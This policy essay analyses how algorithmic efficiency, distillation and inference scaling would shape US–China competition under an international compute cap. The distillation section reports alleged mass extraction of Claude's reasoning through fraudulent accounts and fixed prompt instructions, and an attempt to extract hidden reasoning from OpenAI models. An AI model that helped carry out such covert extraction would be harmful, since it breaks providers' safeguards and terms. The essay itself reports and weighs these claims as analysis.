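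Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer better evidence. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues, that methods for pre-training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began by removing individual improvements from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

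They then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see how each design improved with compute. A modern Transformer and one without the later refinements improved at nearly the same rate, so those refinements seem to help about equally at any scale. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

Their results, extended to the compute levels of 2023, imply a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used, contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total. At very small scales, around 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a gain of only about 20 times.

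The result depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments using at most 10¹⁸ FLOP but draw conclusions about models five orders of magnitude larger. The total also depends heavily on the details of the fit, since the conference listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts it at 6,930 times, about double the current figure.

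Critics also object that the study tested only a handful of innovations. It stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of what DeepSeek and Moonshot are known for. Its estimate of the gain from mixture of experts, a constant factor of 2, comes from other papers. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post about the study, argued that comparisons of this kind underestimate that gain unless researchers tune the amount of data separately for each design. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only part of the field and did not test, among other things, better data or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

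Data may matter more than algorithms. Epoch AI thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. Data also spreads less easily than methods do. A lab can describe in a paper how it filtered its data, but a rival still has to collect, buy or generate its own. A compute cap wouldn't limit spending on data, so the richer companies could keep an advantage in data after losing their advantage in chips.

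### What happens to scale-dependent methods under a cap

Everyone already uses Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, so they give neither country an edge today, but they may suggest what would happen if someone found another method like them. According to Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, or about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

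Suppose a new method behaved in the same way, and the largest American run used 10 units of compute against China's 1. Both sides would benefit, but the American gain would be 2.6 times as large, so the American lead in effective compute would grow from 10:1 to about 26:1. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that the companies with the most compute have gained the most from algorithmic progress.

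Under a ceiling of 0.5 units, both sides would train at the same scale, so the method would no longer favor either. Under a ceiling of 2 units, the United States could still train at twice China's scale, and the method would widen its lead from 2:1 to about 2.7:1. China would then need a 2.7-fold efficiency advantage from other sources to overtake the United States.

American labs might also be less efficient at first, while they adapted their training methods to smaller runs. This handicap probably wouldn't last long, because they already run many small-scale experiments and could read Chinese labs' papers.

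### Training on a rival's answers

Capability can also be transferred through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar answers. If the answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, the student can learn to reason with less trial and error. However, the developer doesn't learn how the teacher was built because, as the legal research institute LawAI points out, it never sees the teacher's weights or code.

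In the best-known demonstration, DeepSeek used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI estimates that the resulting models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and at least hundreds of times less than ordinary models with the same score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The distillation used around 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lowest proposed per-run ceiling.

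Savings on one or two benchmarks overstate the general benefit. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers made other improvements too, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. People comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time, although GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some tests.

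These savings don't account for the compute used to train the teacher. That compute is also left out of the student's training compute, which outsiders use to judge a lab's efficiency. A severalfold saving of this kind could account for most of the apparent Chinese advantage in the comparisons of V4 Pro and R1 with American models, at least if methods improve three- or sixfold a year. The higher estimates of progress already include some of the benefit of distillation, so subtracting it separately would count that part twice.

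Student models also lose much of their teachers' ability when they are much smaller. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, the one with 7 billion scored 49.1, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Students may also do well on benchmarks that resemble their training data and worse elsewhere. A model still seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings.

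### The accusations of 2026

American companies say that Chinese labs have distilled their models on a huge scale. OpenAI told lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to a memo described in Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, Anthropic published larger figures and named more companies. The table gives its February counts, and its September counts as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

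| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic says that the Alibaba accounts added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and that Alibaba used the results to train versions of its Qwen models. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. A lab may not even need accounts, since Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic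 Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other American agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies that month.

The dispute centers on Moonshot's K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the enterprise business behind Kimi, gave the company's denial on July 21 and credited K3's gains to three of its own inventions. One of them, a new optimizer, supposedly lets a model trained on 20 trillion tokens match one trained on 40 trillion, which halves the cost of training. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios then said the government had intelligence showing that Moonshot had relied on Fable, Anthropic's top model. Beijing called the claim unsubstantiated, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that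 Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*.

Outside researchers quickly objected to the lack of public evidence for the White House claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). There is some evidence that Claude's answers ended up in Kimi K3's training data. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. But a model could learn to do this from Claude transcripts on the open web. According to VOA, OpenAI later said that it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

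Several Chinese labs probably distilled American models, but it is much less clear how much of their progress this explains. Anthropic wrote in February that outsiders mistake the resulting gains for innovation, and that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and a count of exchanges measures how much a lab collected, not how much its model improved. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

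The answer seems to differ by company, judging by how many exchanges each collected. If an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half the number used to distill R1 into Qwen. That is too little to explain much about DeepSeek's models, and its far larger July campaign came after it had released V4. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 130 billion tokens, and Alibaba's to about 1.5 trillion, which is enough to matter a great deal. DeepSeek may also have collected data from OpenAI, which hasn't published comparable figures.

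### What a cap would leave to copy

Distillation can help a student model reach its teacher's level with less compute, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't by itself produce capabilities beyond those of the best existing model. So a compute cap affects an efficiency advantage from distillation very differently from one that comes from better methods.

Suppose China appears to be four times as efficient as the United States. The largest American run again uses 10 units of compute, and the largest Chinese run uses 1. The table gives the effective compute of each side's best model, assuming that a student model can match but not surpass its teacher, and that every model in use was trained under the ceiling.

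| Per-run ceiling | Best American model | Best Chinese model, if the advantage comes from methods | Best Chinese model, if it comes from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 units | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 units | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Without a binding cap, an advantage from better methods looks the same as one from distillation. Under a ceiling of 2 units, better methods would put China ahead by a factor of two, while distillation would only bring it level with the United States. Under a ceiling of 0.5 units, distillation would not help, because a Chinese lab could train an equally good model without a teacher. Today's estimates of Chinese efficiency therefore overstate the advantage that would remain under a low ceiling, by the share that depends on American models.

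In practice, the limit is less strict than the one in the table. A student model could somewhat outperform its teachers, because its developer can collect answers from several teachers with different strengths and then improve the student further with reinforcement learning. American models would also keep improving under a cap if their developers found better methods, and Chinese labs would then have each new improvement to copy.

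Anthropic's chips, not Alibaba's, produced the answers in those 151 million exchanges. If a hardware cap limited both countries to the same stock of chips, every answer a Chinese lab extracted from an American model would use up part of the American allowance, and American companies would have even more reason to block such extraction.

Models trained before the cap would matter most in the first years. Unless the agreement forced developers to withdraw them, they would be stronger than anything a lab could legally train from scratch, and both sides could use their outputs to train new models. In the example, an old American model with 10 units of effective compute could help train new models under a ceiling of 0.5, and a fourfold saving would raise the new models to the equivalent of 2. American labs would be better placed to do this because they own the strongest old models and can use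 their full internal outputs. Chinese labs would have to rely on their own older models, openly released ones, and whatever access to American models they could still get.

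## How fast do better algorithms erode a cap, and would a cap slow them?

A new method can spread to both countries and give neither an advantage, but it still weakens a cap. Developers learn to do more with the same compute, so a cap fixed in FLOP allows more capable models each year.

### How quickly a ceiling loses its effect

The lowest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, is 1/500 of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* each year, a run at the ceiling will match a run of Grok 4's size that used the starting date's methods after log(500)/log(*g*) years. The table shows this time for two ceilings, using the range of published estimates of algorithmic progress.

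| Gain in efficiency per year | Ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 6x | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 16x | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 60x | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

The higher rates, which describe catching up with existing capabilities, are the relevant ones here. But they come from a period when developers' compute for experiments grew every year.

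Algorithmic progress is also uneven. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would mean that a training run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what previously took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The change would come almost at once and with little warning.

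This erosion loosens the cap for both countries. If American and Chinese methods improve at the same rate, the cap still binds both, and neither gains on the other. A cap could therefore fail to hold back AI without helping either country overtake the other.

If Chinese labs are *a* times as efficient as American labs and methods improve *g*-fold a year, Chinese labs reach any given capability under the ceiling log(*a*)/log(*g*) years earlier. A 1.5-fold advantage puts them ahead by about four months if methods improve threefold a year, and by just over one month if they improve 60-fold. A fourfold advantage puts them ahead by 15 months at the lower rate and four at the higher.

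Better methods also reduce the size of the computing clusters that inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues propose letting anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. They calculate that these chips, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. If methods improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, and to less than one after three, to give the same assurance. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

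### How much compute does a new method take?

A cap might slow this erosion, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. To study how much they need, Barnett cataloged 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from the companies' earlier models, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He chose innovations that the developers had adopted rather than those that researchers cited most.

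For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some researchers gave him figures directly.

| Innovation | Year | Where researchers developed it | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | United States | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | China | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
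| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | United States | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | United Kingdom and United States | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | China | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | 2024 | China | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | United States and France | 3.9 × 10²³ |

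The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware, including a method of splitting a model across many chips that took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s to test.

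Excluding the nine negligible cases, the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries either, since those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

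The proposed per-run ceilings are much looser than the limits Barnett tested. Two-thirds of the 36 innovations took less than 10²² FLOP and none took more than 4 × 10²³, so even the lowest ceiling would have allowed all of them. Together they took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run.

If the trend continues, the median innovation, excluding those that need few operations, will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop by 2028. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But a cap on each training run would still let a lab spread its experiments over many smaller runs.

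These figures leave out a great deal. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and later teams often spend much more compute to check that a method still works in large models. The catalog also excludes all post-training methods and any methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but a team under a cap could have been more careful and needed less than his figures show.

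Counting innovations also treats them as equally important. In the study of algorithmic progress by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain since 2012. A GPT-2-sized limit would have allowed the Transformer but forbidden Chinchilla scaling. The hardware result is even weaker evidence about China, because Barnett had no hardware figures for 13 of the innovations, including all five that DeepSeek developed.

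### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies use far more compute for research than Barnett's catalog suggests. Final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. That left about $4.5 billion for other research compute at OpenAI in 2024, $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Z.ai.

At $2 per chip-hour and 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, OpenAI's $4.5 billion would buy about 10²⁷ FLOP, several hundred times as much as all 36 innovations took. Even MiniMax's $109 million would buy about twenty times as much as the innovations took. These conversions are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by the price or chip speed used.

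The spending shares are uncertain too. Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' research spending from their stock market filings, then estimated the cost of final runs from FLOP, chip speeds and rental prices. About 40 percent of their estimate for MiniMax's final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would fall from about 23 percent to about 12 percent, close to the shares at OpenAI and Z.ai.

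A large research budget doesn't prove that progress requires one. The money also pays for generating training data and for models that the companies never release. A rich company may run many experiments that add little because it can afford them. Companies behind the frontier presumably need fewer experiments, since they can see what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

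Barnett's figures are therefore probably too low, and company budgets may be too high. The effect of a cap depends on how much the experiments it eliminates would have contributed, which neither source measures. A lab that lost half its compute would presumably drop its least promising experiments, so its progress would probably slow by less than half. A per-run ceiling would probably slow research very little. A limit on total compute could slow it a lot if companies were left with a few percent of what they use now.

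### Which side would improve faster under a cap?

A cap on the size of each training run would leave the United States with most of its advantage in experiments. American companies could also use some of the chips from forbidden training runs for research, but this would add little. If OpenAI had moved all its spending on final training runs to experiments in 2024, its budget for experiments would have grown by only about a tenth.

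Suppose the extra experiments let American methods improve fourfold a year while Chinese methods improve threefold. If neither side learned from the other, a 1.5-fold Chinese efficiency advantage would disappear in about 17 months. Published research and distillation would change that figure, but a cap on run size would still leave the United States better placed to improve its methods.

An equal cap on total compute would remove this advantage. Both countries would have the same amount of compute for experiments, final training runs and users combined. A company with many customers would have to choose between serving them and doing research. The side with the better researchers, or with better judgment about which experiments to run, would improve faster.

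Chinese labs might adapt to such a cap sooner because they are used to having fewer chips. Barnett expects researchers under a tight cap to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, and Chinese researchers may already do this. The idea is plausible but untested, and Barnett's catalog covers a period when leading labs had plenty of compute.

The catalog contains no evidence that DeepSeek's research used unusually little compute. DeepSeek's five innovations, all from 2024, took a median of about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the three 2024 innovations from other countries had almost the same median. Eight papers are too few to be conclusive, and they don't report how many failed experiments each team ran.

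A hardware cap would also affect some kinds of research more than others. Most of the innovations that needed more than eight H100s were ways to split training across many chips. A country with only small clusters would have less use for those methods, so losing them might not hurt it much.

### Lowering the ceiling and watching smaller runs

Governments could offset algorithmic progress by lowering the ceiling. If efficiency improved threefold a year, they would have to cut a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and to 10²² after a little over four. If it improved 60-fold a year, they would have to reach 10²² in just over a year. A 10²² FLOP ceiling would prohibit training runs that 16 H100s could finish in about a week.

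Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the ceiling immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction.

If the ceiling already binds both countries, lowering it takes the same proportion of compute from each. But it would have to be low enough to limit the more efficient side. Suppose a model becomes dangerous above 3 units of effective compute and Chinese labs are 1.5 times as efficient as American ones. The ceiling would have to be 2 units of physical compute to keep Chinese models from exceeding 3 effective units, and American models would be held to 2 effective units because of China's efficiency. Negotiators would also need to know how efficient each side's best lab was,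 and a lab with a better method would have good reason to hide it.

The draft treaty's monitored band lies between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run in this band, the developer would have to submit its code, data and estimated FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could allow only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities. Monitoring these runs would help the technical body notice improvements in efficiency and decide when to lower the ceiling.

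Such inspections could narrow the efficiency gap between the two sides. Inspectors couldn't take data away, but they would see how a rival trained its models. A developer with a secret method would have to show it to the inspectors or stop using it in runs above 10²² FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose more from this than DeepSeek and Moonshot, which already publish many of their methods.

### Restricting research on efficiency

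Lowering the cap works only until dangerous training fits on hardware that nobody can monitor. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to prevent this. Their restrictions would cover research on methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute it needs, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

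A ban would do the most harm to a country that relied on better methods to make up for a shortage of compute. If a freeze left the United States with ten times as much compute as China, better methods would be China's main legal way to catch up. A ban would close that route while the United States kept its chips. The restrictions on chip research would also hurt China, because they would stop Huawei from closing the gap with Nvidia.

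Under an equal cap, neither side could add compute, so both would depend on better methods to improve. The cap would then favor whichever side was ahead in methods when it began, which could be the United States if American labs had been keeping better ones secret.

A ban on research would be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, based partly on the contributors named in reports on models such as GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Perhaps only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development, so governments might be able to track these people.

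But new methods often require little hardware. Of the 23 innovations in Barnett's catalog whose hardware is known, 15 needed no more than 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would allow without monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small team with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military research programs. Even a government with no secret program would struggle to prove that it had none. Barnett points out that recruiting well-known researchers into a secret program might attract attention, but AI systems able to do the research themselves would make tracking people far less useful.

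A country could gain a lot by cheating on a research ban. Secretly doubling its algorithmic efficiency would give it as much effective compute as doubling the size of its training runs, without the extra chips, buildings or electricity that inspectors look for. Inspectors might recognize the new method in a monitored run, but not in smaller runs they never saw. A ban would also stop researchers from publishing the forbidden methods, so a country that cheated might keep its advantage longer than it could today.

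### Do modest models catch up anyway?

Even without a treaty, developers with little compute may eventually come close to the leaders. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues this by comparing two developers. One always spends $1,000 on training a model. The other starts with the same budget but multiplies it by 3.57 each year. Both use the same kind of data and benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold.

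The argument's measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. A published formula gives the loss as *L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7, where *C* is effective compute. The first term shrinks as compute grows, but no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Both developers approach this floor, but the leader gets close to it sooner and then has little left to gain.

With these figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending over 300,000 times as much. After twenty years the gap is about 0.01, and the leader would be spending around $110 trillion on a single model, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Spending can't grow that fast for that long, and slower growth would help the smaller developer. However, an older version of the formula puts the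 peak at about ten years, so the date of convergence is very uncertain.

The real-world evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on a public leaderboard. When they compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen. The argument also assumes that both developers get new methods at the same time, which seems less likely now that American companies publish so little.

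*AI* (2026), a brief on this research from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, concludes that restricting compute may not be enough and suggests that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. Regulating them would raise the same verification problems as a treaty's research ban.

Under this formula, contrary to the earlier conclusion, efficiency does slightly reduce how much a cap sets a side back. Cutting a run the size of Grok 4's to 10²⁴ FLOP would raise its loss from 1.78 to 1.90, an increase of about 0.13 before rounding. For a run the size of Doubao-pro's, the increase would be 0.08 if both countries were equally efficient and 0.07 if Chinese labs were twice as efficient. Greater efficiency makes the increase smaller because returns diminish as loss approaches its floor.

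Whether these differences matter depends on how one measures capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Otherwise, the developer whose compute grows faster keeps or extends its lead.

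They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI system's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. Once a weaker and a stronger model are both nearly perfect at this, the stronger one offers little extra. The other engineer wants the system to handle longer and longer projects on its own, so a stronger model can remain more useful indefinitely. Even when the goal is fewer mistakes, the size of the gap between models depends on how it is measured. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy adds only 0.9 percentage points but requires far more training compute.

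Under a freeze, whether the American lead shrinks depends on how it is measured. Suppose the United States keeps ten times as much compute as China, and methods in both countries improve 2.8-fold a year. The American lead in loss would shrink by about 15 percent a year under the *Meek Models* formula, but the lead in the logarithm of effective compute would stay the same. China could come close to the United States on tasks that a model can eventually do almost perfectly, while remaining just as far behind on tasks where more compute keeps improving performance.

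Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to models trained by reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data. Such models can learn skills that are not in human text, so the fixed floor in the formula may not limit them. They also note that small differences can be decisive in direct competition, such as a game between two systems. A country with less compute could therefore lose such a contest even if its models were almost as good as its rival's by most measures.

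## Does inference scaling return the advantage to the side with more chips?

A training cap doesn't limit how a country uses a finished model. Developers can get better results from the same model by using more compute when they run it, which is called inference scaling, and a country with ten times as many chips can do much more of it. So even if the cap let Chinese labs train the better model, the United States might still get more useful work out of its own model.

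### Uses of compute after pre-training

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is still training, so a per-run ceiling covers it if the treaty counts post-training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Generating a token and training on it takes about eight FLOP per active parameter, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could generate and train on roughly 340 billion tokens within that limit.

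After training, a developer can let a model reason longer before answering, have it attempt one problem many times in parallel and keep the best answer, or run more copies of it on different problems. A cap on compute per training run doesn't limit any of these uses. Barnett says the regime that Scher and colleagues propose would permit inference on existing AI systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. He also thinks inference would be much harder to restrict than training, since a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

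### How much is extra inference worth?

OpenAI published the best-known measurement of inference scaling in September 2024, when it announced its first reasoning model, o1. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's chart shows o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising from around 20 percent to around 80 percent as inference compute grew 100-fold. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score only from around 33 to 66 percent.

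The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If he is right, a ceiling on post-training would still let developers use compute for inference, where it is more productive. Epoch AI agrees that inference often seems the better use, but it doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the chart behind it, the chart has few data points, and developers have probably improved their reinforcement learning since then.

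However, reinforcement learning also affects how much inference a model can use. Ord and Epoch AI agree that it works largely by teaching models to benefit from longer reasoning. Epoch AI adds that it lets models do some tasks they could not have done before with any amount of inference. A tight ceiling on post-training would therefore make America's extra chips less useful too.

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson tried to estimate how much extra inference compute could replace additional training compute. In *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), they studied techniques such as repeated sampling and the search that game-playing programs use to look ahead. For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Where a computer can easily check answers, as in formal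 mathematics and some coding problems, they expected that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute might replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. *How well does RL scale?*, an online version of Ord's other essay, gives a similar rate, with about 1,000 times the inference equivalent to 100 times the training. Both essays draw on Villalobos and Atkinson's report and a 2021 study of a board game, so they are not independent evidence.

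Ruiloba Portilla estimated the rate for modern models from public test results. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but his token counts give a ratio of about 14. The ratio in operations is probably lower still, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token. He also pooled models of different ages and relied on estimates of training compute for most closed models.

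| Source | Extra inference that replaces 10x training compute | Training compute that 10x inference replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10x to 100x | 3x to 10x |
| Ord, rule of thumb | 27x | 5x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14x | 7x |

These rates apply only while extra inference still raises scores. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores eventually level off for models from every period, though newer models can generally use more tokens before that happens.

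The gains also differ between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a given proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's. On an easier test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. These results are compatible with the mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), in which extra inference loses its advantage over extra training as tasks get harder. Extra inference also helps only if the developer can reliably pick out the good answers.

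*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) offers a formula that helps explain why training limits what inference can add:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *G*/*k*^γ

Here *L* is the model's error, *N* its number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *k* the number of attempts the model makes at each problem. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to data. A cap on training compute limits the product of *N* and *D*, because training takes about 6*ND* operations. More chips allow a larger *k*, which shrinks the last term, but even unlimited attempts can't bring the error below the sum of the other three terms.

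Halving a model's size doubles the number of attempts that a fixed inference budget allows. A country short of inference chips would therefore do better to train smaller models on more data, which a per-run ceiling would allow.

### The same model on ten times the chips

Suppose a compute cap leaves both sides with equally good models, and the United States has ten times as many chips to run them. It can then run ten times as many copies and do up to ten times as much work. Translating a million documents comes close to that limit, because the work can be split almost perfectly among the copies. But if a tenth of a project has to be done one step at a time, ten times as many copies will finish it only about 5.3 times as fast.

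Longer tasks also tend to need more tokens, just as longer jobs need more hours of labor. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from inference scaling, which means using more compute on a task of the same size. A country with ten times the chips should be able to complete about ten times as many long tasks.

The United States could instead use its chips to make more attempts at the same problem. The table assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently and that someone can recognize a correct answer.

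| Chance that one attempt succeeds | China, 10 attempts | United States, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The American advantage is tenfold on nearly impossible problems and disappears on easy ones. In practice, the advantage would usually be smaller than in the table, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

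Letting each copy of a model reason ten times longer usually gives much less than ten times the quality. By Ord's rule of thumb, it helps as much as training the model with five times as much compute. Under the *Meek Models* formula, that extra training compute would remove only about 22 percent of the loss that more training could eliminate.

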